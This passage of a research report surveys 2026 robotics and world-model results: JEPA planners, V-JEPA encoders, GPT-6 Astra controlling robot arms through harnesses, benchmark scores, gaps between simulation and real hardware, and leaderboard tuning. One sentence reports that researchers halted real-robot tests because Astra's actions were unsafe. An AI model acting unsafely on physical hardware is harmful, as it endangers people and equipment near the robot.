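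The same paper reports that an unchanged model's success rate could vary by up to 26 percentage points depending on the random seed, the number that determines the test situations. LeWorldModel's two-point lead over DINO-WM on Push-T is therefore no evidence that it is the better model, and many larger differences in this literature may be weak evidence too.

Researchers may be able to reduce the brittleness. *AdaJEPA* (June 2026) describes a model that makes one small training update to itself each time it replans. In a simulated maze, the ordinary version mispredicted and failed when the moving object was lighter or lost speed faster than in training, while the adaptive version could recover and reach its goal. The adaptive version also planned better under the visual changes tested.

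### V-JEPA 2 and its successor

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is still the usual starting point for evidence from real robots. Its 80% success rate at moving a cup came from only ten trials, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 94%. The result was promising as research, but the robot was far too slow for a factory.

The best 2026 evidence for latent prediction comes from simulation. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares V-JEPA encoders with VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing missing pixels, and VideoPrism, which learned mainly by matching related examples and telling unrelated ones apart. Researchers froze each encoder, added the same small predictor and planner, and had a simulated arm open drawers and close doors. Any difference in success should therefore come from the encoder.

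With clear images, both V-JEPA models succeeded nearly every time, and the others failed most attempts. The gap remained wide when the researchers corrupted the images or hid part of the scene. V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 such attempts, VideoPrism 12 and VideoMAEv2 one. On a task the predictor had not been trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about nine-tenths of their usual success rate, while VideoPrism completed five of 40 attempts and VideoMAEv2 none.

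This supports LeCun's argument about pixels better than the earlier comparison with Cosmos, because the systems differ in only one component. It also seems to conflict with the failures on Push-T. Scale may partly explain the difference, since V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video before anyone used it for planning, whereas LeWorldModel was trained on recordings of the task itself. It can't be the whole explanation, because DINO-WM also used an encoder with broad earlier training and did badly on Push-T. Even V-JEPA 2.1 failed more than half the time with degraded images, and a simulated drawer is a fairly easy test.

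### How a general model moves a robot

While JEPA researchers were working on drawers and blocks, other teams were trying GPT-6 Astra on robots. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to connect the model to a pair of robot arms. The connecting software, called a harness, lets the model use a few commands as a chatbot uses a search engine.

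Astra receives an instruction, such as to put a banana in a bowl, along with pictures from the robot's cameras. It writes a short plan and names the objects it needs to find. A separate vision model outlines the banana and the bowl in each picture, and depth cameras turn the outlines into positions in space. Astra then specifies where the gripper should go and at what angle. An ordinary motion controller moves the arm there, or rejects the pose if the arm can't reach it, and reports the outcome. Astra looks at new pictures, closes the gripper, checks again and continues until it decides the task is complete.

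Astra took about 19 such turns per task, at 19 seconds each. An average task lasted 397 seconds and cost $4.87. On ten real tasks with three attempts each, Astra succeeded 29 times out of 30, while MolmoAct2, a specialized VLA, succeeded ten times. MolmoAct2 moved well enough but often failed to follow the instruction. It put a Rubik's cube in a bowl every time but failed all three attempts to put it behind the bowl.

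The harness had a very large effect. With different connecting software, the same Astra model succeeded in only 11 of 30 attempts. Much of the general model's apparent physical skill may therefore depend on the tools that locate the objects and work out how to move the joints. Using these tools is legitimate, since a company can buy them too, but it makes "an LLM controlled a robot" a slightly misleading description.

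Pikus and colleagues also trained a far smaller model to do the same job. They started with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. It usually interpreted the task correctly, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct, and it completed five of the 30 real attempts. They then trained it on 40 simple tasks, such as lifting and stacking, in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, which simulates physics with hand-written rules. Afterward, 85% of its commands were correct and it completed 29 of 30 attempts, the same as Astra. Each task took 146 seconds and cost 29 cents.

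The result is especially relevant to the research claim because Pikus and colleagues work at Luma AI, which makes video generators and had as good a reason as anyone to teach robots with a video model. They instead combined a language model that can process images with a conventional simulator, and needed no recordings from real robots.

### The 74.8% result

The best-known figure for Astra comes from an Nvidia study of RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) ("By 2027, It Isn't Frontier AI Unless General Models Control Robots") reports that the researchers had Astra generate the robot's movements directly, work through a software agent, or supervise a specialized model. Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it generated movements directly, and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which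 supplied tools and kept track of what had happened so far. In the agent setup, it did almost as well with vague instructions as with standard ones, which would be useful in a home.

O’Shei, citing Fortune, gives 51.0% for specialized robot models on the same leaderboard but does not name the model that achieved it. Several systems related to world models have scores on these tasks, so the comparison does include that family:

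| System | Type | Success rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | General model | 74.8% | Nvidia's study |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct control | General model | 66.3% | Nvidia's study |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | Runway |
| Cosmos3 Nano | World action model | 36.8% | RoboLab leaderboard |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | RoboLab leaderboard |

None of the systems in the table is a JEPA planner that searches through possible actions, so the study did not test LeCun's design. The world action models beat π0.5, a widely used VLA, which suggests that learning to predict video helps a robot, but it helped less than using Astra.

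The size of Astra's lead depends on how long it is allowed to work. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which compares Astra with nine specialized systems on RoboLab, reports that it scored 57.1% with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much. With the standard budget, Astra still came first without having trained for the task, but it was only six points ahead of the unnamed model that scored 51.0%.

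### What the simulator leaves out

Astra's 18.56 seconds per decision did not hurt its performance in Nvidia's simulation, because the simulation could pause. On a BMW production line, a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, according to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) ("The Astra Shockwave and the Robotics Industry's 50 Days"). Astra would spend half of that time on one decision, and most tasks need many.

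Simulation also handles contact between objects poorly, because physics engines only approximate how surfaces stick, bend and slip. Small errors matter most when parts fit tightly. In the tests that 虎嗅网 describes, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but managed a round puzzle only twice. Placing a pen in a holder once took it four hours and cost $55. A simulator also lacks the particular parts, dirt and lighting of a given factory, the site-specific data that Russ Tedrake thinks general models will miss.

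Astra did much worse on real robots than in RoboLab. XDOF, which supplies equipment and software for robotics, tests models on two-armed robots with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. People check the recordings for failed grasps and collisions. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra Hits Robot Models Hard Again") reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer version tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks that no earlier model had completed, despite 143 attempts at the T-shirt.

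The same version of Astra scored 19.6% on XDOF's tasks and 29 out of 30 on those chosen by Pikus and colleagues, so quoting any single success rate could mislead. Handling knots and T-shirts is harder than handling bananas and bowls, and the harness probably differed as well.

Simulated scores can also hide safety problems. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra beat all 40 public robot controllers on 42 simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, though its average success rate was only 22.48%. The researchers had to stop testing on a real robot because Astra's actions were unsafe. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot company Galbot tested Astra on tasks ranging from navigation to finger movements. Astra followed 92% of route instructions successfully but struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers around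 an object.

### Robots that practice in generated worlds

Companies that sell generated worlds could make their strongest case with a robot that practiced only inside a world model and then worked reliably on real hardware, with the number of trials stated. Such results are hard to find for 2026. World Labs' hour of unattended work comes closest, but its robots practiced in a simulation that engineers had rebuilt from recordings of the real task. Runway compared simulated and real scores, but it was testing controllers, not training them.

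Nvidia's researchers are working on combining world models with conventional simulators. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes GRAIL, which uses world models to help produce objects and scenes that a humanoid can use to learn to walk and handle things. The scenes are meant for a conventional simulator, so engineers don't have to rely on a neural network to get the physics right. GRAIL was one of six finalists for the best-paper awards at the robotics conference CoRL.

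*WorldBench* (2026) tests whether video-based world models, including Cosmos, get physical quantities right as well as looking plausible. The models often showed a ball following a convincing curve but didn't make it accelerate at gravity's 9.8 meters per second squared. A ball dropped from one meter should land after 0.45 seconds, but it lands after 0.64 if a model halves gravity. A film audience would probably miss the error, but a robot that learned to catch in the generated world would close its hand too late.

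Ha and Schmidhuber had the same kind of problem with their learned simulation of the video game Doom. The hand-coded simulator that Pikus and colleagues used also has errors, but engineers can read its rules and change the value it uses for gravity.

### Leaderboards and tuning

Video-based world models are also hard to benchmark because someone has to decide what counts as a good video. WorldModelBench scores clips on whether they follow the instruction, look coherent and obey basic physics, such as solid objects not passing through each other. WorldArena also scores how useful the model is to a robot, for example as a planner or a source of training data. The robot tests are better evidence for a company deciding what to build, since a model can produce beautiful video and still be useless for controlling a robot.

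Developers can tune a model to public test data even if they never train it on the answers. Suppose a team has ten versions of a model that all succeed 50% of the time, and tests each one 50 times. By luck alone, the best version will typically score about 61%. If the team publishes that result, the score is about 11 points higher even though the model is no better. A rival can then take the lead by doing the same with 20 versions.

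Frequent changes at the top of a leaderboard are therefore ambiguous. The robotics company Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that nine of the ten highest-ranked robot controllers in its index on 23 November had come out in the previous three months, and that LLMs held the top two places. Over the same period, the share of tasks that the best controller could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. Playground offers to evaluate other companies' models, so it benefits from interest in rankings.

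Most of that improvement is probably real. Tuning could explain a gain of a few points on a public simulation, but it doesn't easily explain a robot unfolding a T-shirt for the first time. XDOF's doubled score is an average over all 16 tasks on real hardware, and it reflects gains on many of them. The small differences between world action models, such as Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action, are much less certain.

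Evaluators can make a test harder to tune for by changing it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each language model gets five practice attempts at a task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A method that worked only with one background color, as several JEPA planners did on Push-T, would fail in these scenes.

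### Whether LLMs can handle the physical world

According to Tech Times, LeCun told MIT Technology Review in January that LLMs "are limited to the discrete world of text" and "can't predict the consequences of their actions". The JEPA preprints have no bearing on either statement, because a proof that one method can recover joint angles does not show that LLMs can't.

The tests of Astra count against the practical version of LeCun's claim. He was describing a permanent limit, but by September Astra, a model descended from LLMs, was beating most specialized robot controllers. He was nearly right about the models that existed when he spoke. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash did much worse than Astra on RoboDojo with the same interface. Astra may not count as a pure LLM, but no frontier lab is proposing to put a text-only system in a robot.

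The statement about consequences is harder to judge, because nearly all these tests measure success rather than prediction. Astra looks at the scene after every movement, so it can complete a task by noticing and correcting its mistakes. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* gives examples in which Astra changed its estimate of an object's position after seeing the result of a movement. Someone who can't predict where a push will send a cup can still get it across a table with enough small pushes. Throwing or catching the cup would be a better test of LeCun's point, because there is no time to look again and correct a mistake.

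Astra gave robotics companies choosing their research in late 2026 a good reason to try a general model first. 虎嗅网 reports that funding for Chinese robotics companies fell in September and that investors had begun to ask whether a general model might replace a startup's product. World models had no comparable result, though Nvidia's GR00T 2, built on Cosmos, showed that video prediction could help a robot learn a new task from five demonstrations.

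Experts had not settled on one method. According to the investor Chen Zhe, cited by 虎嗅网, about a third of the people at the robotics conference IROS in late September thought language models would eventually solve everything, some thought they never would, and the largest group expected general and specialized models to do different jobs. One experiment supports the last view. When Astra reviewed a VLA's proposed movements instead of controlling the robot itself, the VLA's success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining.
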